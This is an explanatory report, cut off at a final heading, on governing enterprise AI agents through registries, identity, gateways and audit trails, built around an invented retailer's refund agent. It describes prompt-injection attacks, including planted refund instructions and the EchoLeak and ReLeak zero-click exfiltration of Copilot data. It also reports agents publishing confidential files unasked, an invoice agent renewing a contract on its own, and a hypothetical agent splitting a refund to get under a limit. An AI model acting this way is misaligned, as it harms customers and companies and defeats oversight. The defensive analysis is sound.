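# Governing AI agents inside companies: registries, identity, gateways and audit trails

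## What enterprise AI agents are and what governing them requires

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that can, for example, query a database, issue a refund or send an email. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists customer service, enterprise security and software development among the jobs organisations now give to agents. A large company may run many agents at once, built by different teams and connected to the same internal systems.

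Governing agents means knowing which ones exist, limiting what each may do, checking their actions before they take effect and recording them afterwards. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes the aim as balancing the share of tasks that agents complete against the legal, data-breach and reputational costs of running them. A company has to consider both because it could bring those costs to zero by switching the agents off.

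The example throughout is an invented retailer's customer-service agent that can read support tickets, look up customer accounts, issue refunds and email customers. Even these few tools give it access to private data and money, although much of the text it reads is written by strangers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out this agent.

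### How an agent takes an action

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the inputs the tool accepts. When the model outputs a request in that format, the surrounding application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as text. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs either another request or a final answer.

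Suppose a customer named Maria writes that the kettle she ordered arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

1. The application sends the model the retailer's instructions, the four tool descriptions and the task of handling ticket 7731. The model outputs a request to read that ticket, and the application fetches Maria's message.
2. The model outputs a request to look up the account under Maria's email address. The result contains her order, the price of $45 and the delivery date.
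3. The model outputs a refund request with the order number and the amount. The application calls the payment system and adds its confirmation to the conversation.
4. The model outputs an email to Maria, and the application sends it.
5. The model outputs a closing note with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

That makes four tool calls and five runs of the model. The sequence of steps is the agent's execution path.

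When the model requests a refund, ordinary software must process the request before any money moves, and that software can block it. Most of the controls that a company can place on an agent depend on this intermediate step, but the company does not always run the software that performs it. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers. The customer's application usually receives information about those calls only after they have finished, so a check in the retailer's code would come too late to stop them.

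The loop also keeps all earlier text in the model's input. When the model outputs the refund request in step 3, that input still includes Maria's full message, in the same stream of text as the retailer's instructions.

### Why rules for programs and for staff fit badly

A conventional refund program would take the same steps in an order that a programmer fixed in advance, and a tester could try every branch before launch. The agent's path takes shape only as it runs. On one run it refunds Maria at once; on another it first emails her for a photograph, or checks whether she has claimed for other broken goods. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. They argue that testing at design time cannot verify "the" behaviour of such a system, because it has no single behaviour. (Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but this part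 of the argument needs none.)

Delegation widens the range further. If the retailer's agent passes a damage claim to another agent, that agent follows its own path, and its answer enters the first agent's conversation. An agent that can write and run code can also build a new way to send email that bypasses the approved tool. The retailer's agent can't write and run code, and withholding that ability is one of the easier decisions the retailer can make.

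Comparing an agent to a new employee also obscures three differences. Agents work at a speed and scale that people cannot match, as NIST points out, so an agent that misreads the returns policy can make thousands of bad refunds before someone notices, while a clerk would make a few dozen. A clerk who lacks access to a screen will normally go to a supervisor, but an agent pursuing a goal may try other tools or use a forgotten credential it finds. And a company cannot discipline an agent, so a named person must own it and be responsible for it.

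Having a person approve the agent's actions works when those actions are rare and costly. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But people asked to approve every ticket learn to click "allow" without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer who sees only the proposed action may miss a violation in an earlier step. The retailer might therefore reserve approval for refunds above some amount, and it would need something other than a person to handle the rest.

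### Terms for access, protocols and attacks

Authentication verifies that a party is who it claims to be. When the payment system receives a refund request, it has to confirm that the request comes from the customer-service agent and not from another program on the network. Authorization is the separate decision about what that party may do. The payment system can recognise the agent and still refuse a $900 refund.

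Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs. Under this principle, an agent handling a customer's ticket can open that customer's account but cannot export the whole customer table. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example that breaks it, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who made the request.

An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each call to a service. It works for whoever holds it, so it does not prove who is making the call. If a retailer leaves its payment key in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can issue refunds.

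An access token is a short-lived signed credential that lets its holder use a named resource. The retailer's identity provider, the system that authenticates people and software, might issue the agent a token that the payment system accepts for ten minutes and the email system rejects. Anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires, unless the service also requires proof that the sender is the party it was issued to.

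MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common protocol that agents use to find and call tools. The retailer's order department might run an MCP server, a program that offers the account lookup and the refund as tools. The agent's software requests the list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and later calls the one the model picks. The server may tailor the list to the permissions that come with the request, so an agent without refund rights need not see the refund tool. Since a July 2026 revision, every request also carries the name of the client software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client fills in that name itself, so the name does not authenticate it.

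A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to describe themselves to one another and exchange tasks. An agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it. If a courier company ran a claims agent, the retailer's agent could read its card, send it the claim for the cracked kettle and receive the outcome. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). A signature lets the retailer verify whose card it is reading, but not whether the courier's agent does its job well.

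Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as instructions. For example, a fraudster could add a line to a support ticket telling the agent to refund six other orders to a new card. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that this weakness arises because a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it, whereas a database can keep commands separate from stored data. He doubts that anyone will eliminate the problem, and advises designers to limit the damage that a misled model can do.

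Data leakage occurs when information reaches a person or system not entitled to it. An attack can cause it, but so can a mistake. For example, an agent might confuse two customers named Maria Lopez and email one of them the other's address.

### The five parts of a governance system

The controls that a company needs fall into five parts, each of which deals with a different question.

| Part | Question | For the retailer's agent |
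|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | What exists, and what has the company approved? | An entry with the agent's owner, purpose, version and four approved tools |
| Agent identity | Who is making this request? | An identifier and credentials that no other agent shares |
| Policy | What may this agent do? | Refunds of up to $100, and only on the order that the ticket concerns |
| Agent gateway | Where does the check happen? | A checkpoint between the agent and its tools |
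| Audit trail | What happened, and on whose authority? | A record that links Maria's ticket to the refund and to the rule that allowed it |

Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, uses nearly this division. Its fifth component is observability, which means data about traffic through the gateway. An audit trail must hold more than traffic data, because a reviewer must be able to trace an action to the person who authorised it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, also treats identification, authorization, delegation and logging as separate problems.

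Maria's refund passes through all five. The application sends the model's refund request to the gateway along with the agent's access token. The gateway verifies the token, confirms that the registry lists both the agent and the refund tool, and passes the request to a policy engine. The policy engine compares the request with written rules and returns a decision. The amount is $45 and the order matches the ticket, so the gateway forwards the call to the payment system and writes a record. If no rule had expressly permitted the refund, the gateway would have refused it. This approach is called default deny, and Google Cloud applies it to every connection between an agent and a tool.

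Identity checks alone would not stop the fraudster's ticket. The agent that sends the six extra refund requests is the real one, with a real token, so authentication succeeds each time. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider steers into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The retailer blocks the six requests only because a separate rule ties a refund to the order in the ticket. A company that saves money by building only one or two of these parts, usually identity because it already has systems for it, would let such requests through if it skipped that rule.

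Rules also need a component that applies them to each call. The retailer could write its refund limit into the model's instructions, and the model would then exceed the limit less often. Kaptein and colleagues call this useful but not enforcement, since nothing stops the call if the model outputs it anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent whose permissions the system checks once at start-up instead of on each request. An attacker who has taken over a third-party scheduling component uses the stored approval to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

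A gateway can make that check, but it can only apply different rules to agents with separate identities. If the customer-service agent shares an API key with an agent that analyses returns, the gateway can't tell them apart. It must either let both issue refunds or block both, even though only the customer-service agent needs to issue them. The audit trail will also record both agents under the same name.

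A registry helps a company find agents that should have been shut down but still have valid credentials. Suppose a contractor built a second refund agent for the holiday season and nobody switched it off. Its token still works and the rules still permit its refunds. Only a registry entry with an owner and an end date shows that it should be gone, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running and denying access to any that are not listed. The company needs a gateway to enforce this, because a registry alone can't stop the agent from issuing refunds.

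The audit trail is for investigating problems afterward, and it is the only part that doesn't block actions as they happen. The retailer needs it the following week, when Maria's bank shows two refunds for one kettle, or when the retailer finds the fraudster's ticket and has to work out which other tickets contained the same line. Payment records alone would list the refunds but not the messages that triggered them.

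Even with all five in place, how well they prevent harm depends heavily on how much context the rules cover. Suppose an agent is allowed to look up accounts and email customers. If it looks up one customer's account and emails the contents to another, it leaks data even though each call is within its permissions. A gateway that evaluates every request in isolation will allow both calls.

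## Assessing how an agent could be hijacked or leak data

The retailer needs to know what could go wrong with this agent before deciding which controls to build. An outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads. The agent can disclose private information by mistake, with no attacker involved. It can also take several steps that the company permits individually but would never have approved together. A defence against one of these problems often doesn't prevent the others.

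### Listing what the agent can reach

The assessment starts by listing what the agent reads, which private data it can reach, what it can change and where it can send information. The less obvious entries usually matter more than the obvious ones, which take a few minutes to list.

| List | Obvious entry for the retailer's agent | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Support tickets | Names and delivery notes that customers typed into their accounts |
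| Private data it can reach | Customer accounts | Earlier tickets still in the conversation |
| What it can change | Refunds | The card that receives the refund, if the tool accepts a new one |
| Where it can send information | Emails to customers | Images and links in those emails; a free-text note on a refund |

The retailer should also record who can write to each source the agent reads. A delivery note that a fraudster typed two years ago can contain instructions for the agent, just as a new ticket can.

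The next step is to work out how much harm the agent could complete before anyone else can intervene. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, calls this the maximum completed effect. Without limits, the retailer's agent could refund a long series of orders and email one customer's details to another. The retailer might recover the money, but it can't recall the email. The guide discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It points out that even if a person approves each reply, the agent has already read sensitive records and could still send data out through any other route it is permitted to use. The retailer therefore has to limit both what the agent reads and what it sends, then go through the lists again to see what harm is still possible when those limits work.

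### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of entries are much more dangerous than others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The theft fails if any of the three is missing, because the attacker's text must reach the agent through the untrusted content, and the agent must then fetch the private data and send it out.

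A channel for sending data out is the hardest condition to rule out. Any tool that can make a web request can send data out, and so can an image that loads automatically or a link that a user clicks. A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub that could read public comments, read private code and publish changes. More often the conditions come from different tools, which is why he worries that MCP makes it easy to combine tools. The retailer should repeat the test whenever a team adds a tool, even one that looks harmless.

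Willison's test is about stolen data, so it misses the fraudster whose ticket asks for six refunds to a new card. That attack takes money and needs no private information to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this case too. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
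- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session (one continuous conversation that starts with an empty context). If a task needs all three, the agent should not run unless a person approves its actions or they pass some other reliable check.

An agent's configuration may change while it is running. Meta describes an agent that starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Instructions planted in a web page may still be in its conversation, but the agent can no longer send anything to whoever planted them.

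Meta offers the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions, and consent fatigue can defeat its approval step.

### What each removal would cost the retailer

The retailer's agent fails both tests. It reads strangers' messages, it can open customer accounts, and it can send email and move money. Removing any one of these three abilities would fix this, but would also make the agent less useful.

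The inbox assistant in Meta's example avoids untrusted text by reading only mail from trusted senders, but a shop can't limit itself to trusted customers. It could replace the message box with a form that takes an order number and a reason from a menu. Maria could pick "arrived damaged" and get her $45 back. But a customer with an unusual problem couldn't explain it, and the shop would hardly need an agent, since an ordinary program could process the forms.

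Without access to **private data**, the agent could still explain the returns policy, but it couldn't look up Maria's order. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which describes a joint exercise with South Korea's AI safety institute, says that customer service is a common use of agents and that agents often need personal or confidential data to work well.

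**Outward actions.** The agent could draft each reply and refund for a clerk to approve. If the retailer receives 2,000 tickets a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes nearly 17 hours of staff time a day.

Meta also accepts a narrower limit on outward actions, under which the agent emails only trusted recipients. This works well for an inbox assistant but badly for customer support, because the stranger who writes the ticket also receives the reply. The approved list would include any fraudster with an account at the shop.

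A better option for the retailer is to limit two of the elements, data access and outgoing email, to the customer who sent the ticket. The account lookup could open only that customer's account, and the email tool could send messages only to the address on it. Refunds could go only to the card used for the purchase. If the fraudster then plants instructions, the agent can send him only his own data. He could still falsely claim that a kettle was broken, but he could do that with a human clerk too.

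Strictly speaking, this agent still has all three of Meta's properties, so the retailer would be departing from the rule and relying on its own reasoning. The design requires the retailer to verify who sent each ticket, since anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. Each ticket needs a new session, or the previous customer's account will still be in the conversation. The limits must be in the tools or the gateway, not just in the model's prompt. The agent also becomes less helpful to some honest people, such as someone who received the kettle as a gift and asks about an order on another person's account.

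### Two incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. It meets two of Willison's conditions by design, because it can read private data and outsiders can send those employees email. In 2025 and again in 2026, researchers showed that it also met the third, a way to send data out.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the earlier case. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer contained internal information in a form that the employee's own software automatically sent to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a list of its tools alone would not have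 shown that data could leak this way. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the security company's database of software flaws, the exposed data could include chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations.

The boundary between external and internal text failed first. Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never have placed an external email in the same stream as internal documents. Three safeguards behind that boundary also failed: a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outbound links, and a restriction on which sites the interface could contact. The data left through a Microsoft service that the restriction allowed.

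Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Willison lists similar exploits against commercial products going back to April 2023, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of prompt injection causing real data theft from a production system.

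On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to take data out of Copilot with an email that nobody opened. Simonovich wrote it for Cato Networks, which sells security products for AI agents. As before, an attacker could reach work emails, chats and files. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. According to its documentation, Copilot's sandbox, an isolated area for running code, blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

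*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. A security vendor has an interest in saying so, but other findings from the same year support the complaint. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that took one click to exploit. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another flaw, which the security company Varonis had found and Microsoft had patched.

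The flaws recur partly because vendors, as Willison observes, usually close only the channel through which the data left. The assistant still reads outside mail and private files, so the next open channel completes the trifecta again. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft went further after EchoLeak and added options that keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. With those options on, Copilot may miss relevant mail. A company that buys such an assistant can't fix the vendor's filters, but it can decide which files the assistant may read.

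### How often planted instructions succeed

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark, published in November 2026, measures how often attacks succeed against 22 models. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, took professional tasks from an existing test set, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had seen in real products. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft, ransomware or tampering with systems.

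| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the 21 models in the original test, attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time. The choice of model matters a great deal, and a newer version isn't always safer, as the two Kimi models show. The order at the top is less certain. All the published percentages fit 210 runs per model, in which case Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks. PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks, so these rates describe skilled attackers, not the average hostile ticket.

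Model developers publish their own test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared two from spring 2026, for models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser against an attacker that adapts its approach. Attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only against a fixed set of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It reported a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The two companies' figures can't be compared because only Anthropic's attacker could adapt.

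Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition in which human attackers tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least some of the time against every model.

An agent's task can matter as much as its model. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a post from a company that sells login and access software, draws on Anthropic's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with wider access, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. WorkOS goes too far in attributing the whole difference to the available actions, because an agent that works through a screen also reads different material from one that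 edits code. Still, the retailer can't assume that a success rate from a coding test holds for an agent that answers customers. It would have to plant harmless test instructions in its own tickets and check every tool call that follows, because the agent may leak data earlier in the run and still send the customer a polite final reply.

### What a 0.5% success rate means over many attempts

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds safe. But sending a ticket costs a fraudster almost nothing, so he can try many times. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

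1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.367 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. At 2,000 tickets a day, those 200 attempts would be a tenth of one day's mail.

Real attempts are not independent, because they share the same model, the same safeguards and often much of the same text. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over 200 planted texts, one of which always works and the rest never do. A fraudster who picks one text at random and sends it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of success, the same as if he had sent it once, while one who sends all 200 texts is certain to succeed.

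A single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If repeated attempts had been independent, the attacker would have had a 79% chance of at least one success by the eighth, but according to WorkOS, the measured rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th. Most of the attacks that worked did so early, and in some situations all 200 attempts failed.

Other effects raise the risk. An attacker who sees the agent's replies can learn from each failure, and a text that works against one company may work against every company that uses the same model and safeguards. The retailer can lower the risk if it notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender. The 63% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows why a company should limit what a hijacked agent can do even when the published success rate is close to zero.

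### Disclosure with no attacker

Agents also leak data when nobody has tried to trick them. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a test in which the data security company Cyberhaven ran 100 simulated marketing tasks on five models. Each agent had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. It could consult internal documents that contained the figures it needed, but also customer data and board papers labelled confidential.

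Agents published confidential information in 87 of the 100 runs. Three open-weight models did so in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those runs published entire confidential files. The other two models disclosed confidential information in 30 of their 40 runs. Agents often noted during the task that the material was confidential and then published it anyway.

Asking a person for permission helped little. The simulated user answered every request by telling the agent to use its own judgement, so this was a weak test of approval. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent had never mentioned the sensitive material to the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. An approval step that relies on the agent to stop and describe its action accurately will fail in these cases. The retailer would need separate software to hold the message back and show a clerk exactly what it contains.

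An automated system classified the outcomes. Human reviewers examined 29 of the runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the detailed classification in 26. The test covered only one task in one simulated company, so 87% is not a general leak rate. Cyberhaven (2026) had launched a security product for agents earlier the same month, but the test did not include it.

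The Rule of Two would not have prevented these leaks. The agents had private data and an outward channel, but they read only internal documents and so had no untrusted input. The rule allows that combination. A company that stops its assessment once an agent passes the rule will miss this kind of failure.

Other tests have found the same problem at lower rates. CI-Work, a study with 125 simulated workplace tasks, found that models violated privacy in 16% to 51% of cases, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. One agent negotiating a software renewal gave the vendor suitable facts, such as current usage, but also disclosed information it should have withheld. Models that completed more tasks often committed more violations. In tests by the UKP Lab, a German research group, GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time, and a support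 agent that refused that often would leave the retailer's staff with much of their old work.

These leaks also happen outside the laboratory. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 images into public code repositories, and that some of the images showed customer records and unreleased features. The retailer's agent could leak data in a similar way, on a small scale, by pasting a whole account record into a reply when Maria needed only her delivery date. Returning fewer fields from the account lookup is a small change that would prevent much of this, because the agent can't disclose data it never received.

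### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can also cause harm without disclosing anything or following planted text. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and pays to renew it so it can continue its work. The payment passes each check because the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit. But the renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A clerk would probably have recognised the new commitment and asked a manager.

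The retailer's refund limit has a similar gap. Suppose a customer returns a $240 coffee machine. The agent requests a $240 refund, and the gateway refuses it because the limit is $100. The agent then issues three refunds of $80 each. Each refund is under the limit and is for the order in the ticket, but together they bypass the review that the limit was meant to trigger. No outsider has planted instructions, so a filter for them would not stop these refunds.

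To find such gaps, the retailer can check each ordered pair of tools, including each tool followed by itself, for what the second step could do with the result of the first. Examples are the account lookup followed by an email, and two refunds in a row. Four tools give 16 pairs, which a team can review in an afternoon, but twenty tools give 400. Checking pairs may also miss harm that takes more than two steps, as the three-part refund shows. For longer sequences, the retailer needs rules based on what the agent has already done.

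## Building a registry of agents and tools

The assessment above covers an agent the retailer already knows about. Other teams may have built agents that nobody in security has heard of, such as one a homeware buyer set up to email suppliers. The retailer builds its registry by finding all its agents, writing a record for each and deciding which to approve. It then has to keep the records accurate as agents change and people leave.

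### Finding the agents

No single source shows every agent.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms' inventories | Agents that run on the platform's own agent service | Agents on ordinary servers or on another company's cloud |
| Identity logs | Agents that sign in under their own identity | Agents that use an employee's login or a shared API key |
| Network traffic | Programs that call a model provider or an MCP server | Agents inside bought software, which run on the vendor's servers |
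| Developer machines | Coding assistants and other agents that staff installed | Contractors' computers, and programs the scanner doesn't recognise |

Platform inventories take the least work, but they cover less than a buyer might expect. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, can list agents from every account in an organisation. However, it automatically detects only agents and gateways that run on AgentCore, its agent-hosting service, and it works in one Region (a geographic group of data centres) at a time. According to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, Google's registry automatically picks up agents only in the project (a group of cloud resources) where the company enabled the registry. On Google's container service, a developer must also label the program as an agent, so automatic registration will miss agents whose developers don't know the rule.

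Whether identity logs reveal an agent depends on how it signs in. The administration pages of Entra, Microsoft's identity system, show only agents that have an Entra agent identity. If the homeware buyer's agent signs in with the buyer's password, the logs record its activity as the buyer's, though odd hours or unusual speed may hint at an agent.

Network logs can reveal unknown tools as well as unknown agents. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity* explains how administrators can search the gateway's logs for unregistered destinations. These logs cover only traffic through the gateway. Elsewhere on the network, a call to a model provider may come from an agent or from an employee using a chatbot, so someone has to check which.

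Agents on staff computers can read files and run code without using the company's cloud. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a Microsoft scan for such agents on Windows devices. In May 2026, the preview looked for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, and Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. The retailer will probably learn more about agents inside the software it buys from its purchase records than from any scan.

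### Estimating how many agents remain unfound

Suppose the platform inventories list 120 agents and the identity logs show 90, with 60 agents in both. The retailer has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. It can estimate the total with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals they can't all catch.

The identity logs show 60 of the 120 agents in the inventories, or half. If they also show half of all the agents in the company, then the 90 agents in the logs are half of the total:

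N ≈ (120 × 90) / 60 = 180.

About 30 agents would remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the total is 161 to 198 agents, which would leave 11 to 48 unfound.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one source makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. In practice, both sources often miss the same agents. Suppose 60 more agents run on laptops under employees' own passwords. Neither source records them, so the three counts and the estimate of 180 stay the same. But the true total is 240, and 90 agents remain unfound.

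The estimate also comes out too low when the link between the sources is weaker. A careful team deploys its agent on the official platform and gives it an identity, so the agent appears in both lists, while a hurried team does neither. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate.

Missed matches between the two lists raise the estimate instead. AWS names each detected record after its account, Region and resource number instead of the agent's display name, so one agent can look like two. If the retailer overlooks 15 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises to (120 × 90) / 45 = 240. Once it has checked the matches, the retailer should treat 180 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. Searching a few randomly chosen teams by hand would also help, because people can point out agents that neither source detects.

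### Writing a record for each agent

The record for the customer-service agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | customer-service-agent |
| Owner | Priya Nair, head of customer support (deputy: Tom Walsh) |
| Purpose | Answer support tickets and refund returned or damaged goods |
| Version | 3.2, with a hash of the agent's definition |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, with automatic upgrades turned off |
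| Tools | Read a ticket; look up the sender's account; refund up to $100 to the original card; email the address on the account |
| Data sensitivity | Confidential: names, addresses and order histories |
| Risk class | High: reads strangers' messages, opens private data and moves money |
| Identity | The identifier that the payment and email systems recognise |
| Status | Approved on November 16, 2026, by the security team |
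| Review date | February 15, 2027, or sooner if the model or tools change |

An agent's registered purpose should be narrow enough for a reviewer to notice when the agent goes beyond it. "Help customers" would cover almost anything. The review date matters most for an agent that nobody has changed in months, since no update will prompt a review.

Tools need records of their own. The payments team owns the refund tool, and the tool's record should list the inputs it accepts and the agents that use it. Suppose the payments team plans to add an optional field for a different card number. The customer-service agent's record says that refunds go "to the original card", which may no longer be true after the change. If the tool's record lists the agents that use it, the payments team knows to warn Priya first.

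Commercial registries don't always require the most useful fields. AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary*, which defines how a record appears in a list, requires a name, type, version and status. The description is optional and there is no owner field, so a company has to add one in custom metadata. Microsoft's registry includes ownership, permissions and data access, but Pozin and Baroudi note that some agents have fewer fields, depending on the platform and how developers built them. Kaptein and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the policy engine rejects an agent before its first task if its record lacks an owner, purpose or risk class.

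### What an agent's own description proves

Much of the information in a registry comes from developers describing their own products. An agent that uses A2A publishes a card at a standard web address, and Google's registry can read the agent's skills from it. If an agent doesn't use A2A, the registry can record that it exists but can't automatically capture its address, identity or skills.

MCP has a public catalogue, the MCP Registry, which describes MCP servers and lists where to get them. A publisher must show that it controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a repost of an AWS article, presents an open specification for finding agents and tools across environments. The registry and the specification help the retailer find a courier's claims agent or a ready-made tool, but the retailer still needs its own registry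 to record which ones it has approved.

None of these efforts shows that a description is true. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* says the registry validates records against the MCP and A2A formats "to ensure correctness", but a format check can only find missing or malformed fields. The courier's card might list "assess damage claims" in the correct format while the agent approves every claim or keeps the customers' addresses. Proof that the courier controls its web domain wouldn't reveal either problem.

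False descriptions do more harm when software chooses the agent. Caylent's *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry* describes a customer project in which an orchestrator, an agent that passes work to other agents, searched the registry for specialists at runtime. An orchestrator that relies on an exaggerated description can assign an agent work that it does badly. Tool descriptions also enter the model's input, so a malicious one can carry a prompt injection. The person who approves a tool should check its description for this.

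### Approving and publishing

AWS's registry uses a typical approval process. A publisher creates a draft record and submits it, which makes it pending. A curator then approves or rejects it, and can later mark it as deprecated when the company no longer wants people to use the agent. Only approved records appear in search. AWS (2026) announced the registry's general release on August 31, 2026. AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* gives August 6, which was probably the planned date, since AWS wrote the guide before the release.

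The guide lists separate permissions for submitting a record and for changing its status, so a company can stop developers from approving their own agents. It also describes a setting that approves every submission automatically, in which case "approved" means only that someone submitted the record.

Manual review can also be weak. In its launch post, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, AWS acknowledges that curators can see only what the publisher provides. The registry has no built-in approval workflow. AWS recommends that companies at least check for duplicates, run security scans and have a person sign off. It also plans to add its own security assessments.

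For the customer-service agent, the reviewer should check the refund limit in the payment system rather than rely on the record. The reviewer should also run the planted-instruction tests from the risk assessment and ask Priya whether she has agreed to be the owner. These checks might take an afternoon, which is reasonable for an agent that can spend money. An agent that only answers questions about the public returns policy needs much less checking.

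Publishing an approved record lets other teams find the refund agent, so they don't build a second one. But AWS warns that a record may include internal addresses or design details that would help an attacker. At launch, anyone with permission to search an AWS registry could see every approved record in it. The retailer should therefore leave sensitive details out of the published description, or keep a separate registry for high-risk agents. Staff would then have to search both registries, because each AWS search covers only one.

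Caylent, which sells consulting on the product, points out that deployment, approval and discovery are separate states. A new version of an agent can go live even if its record has failed to update or is still awaiting review. Caylent advises teams to treat a release as finished only once the right record appears in search.

### Catching changes after approval

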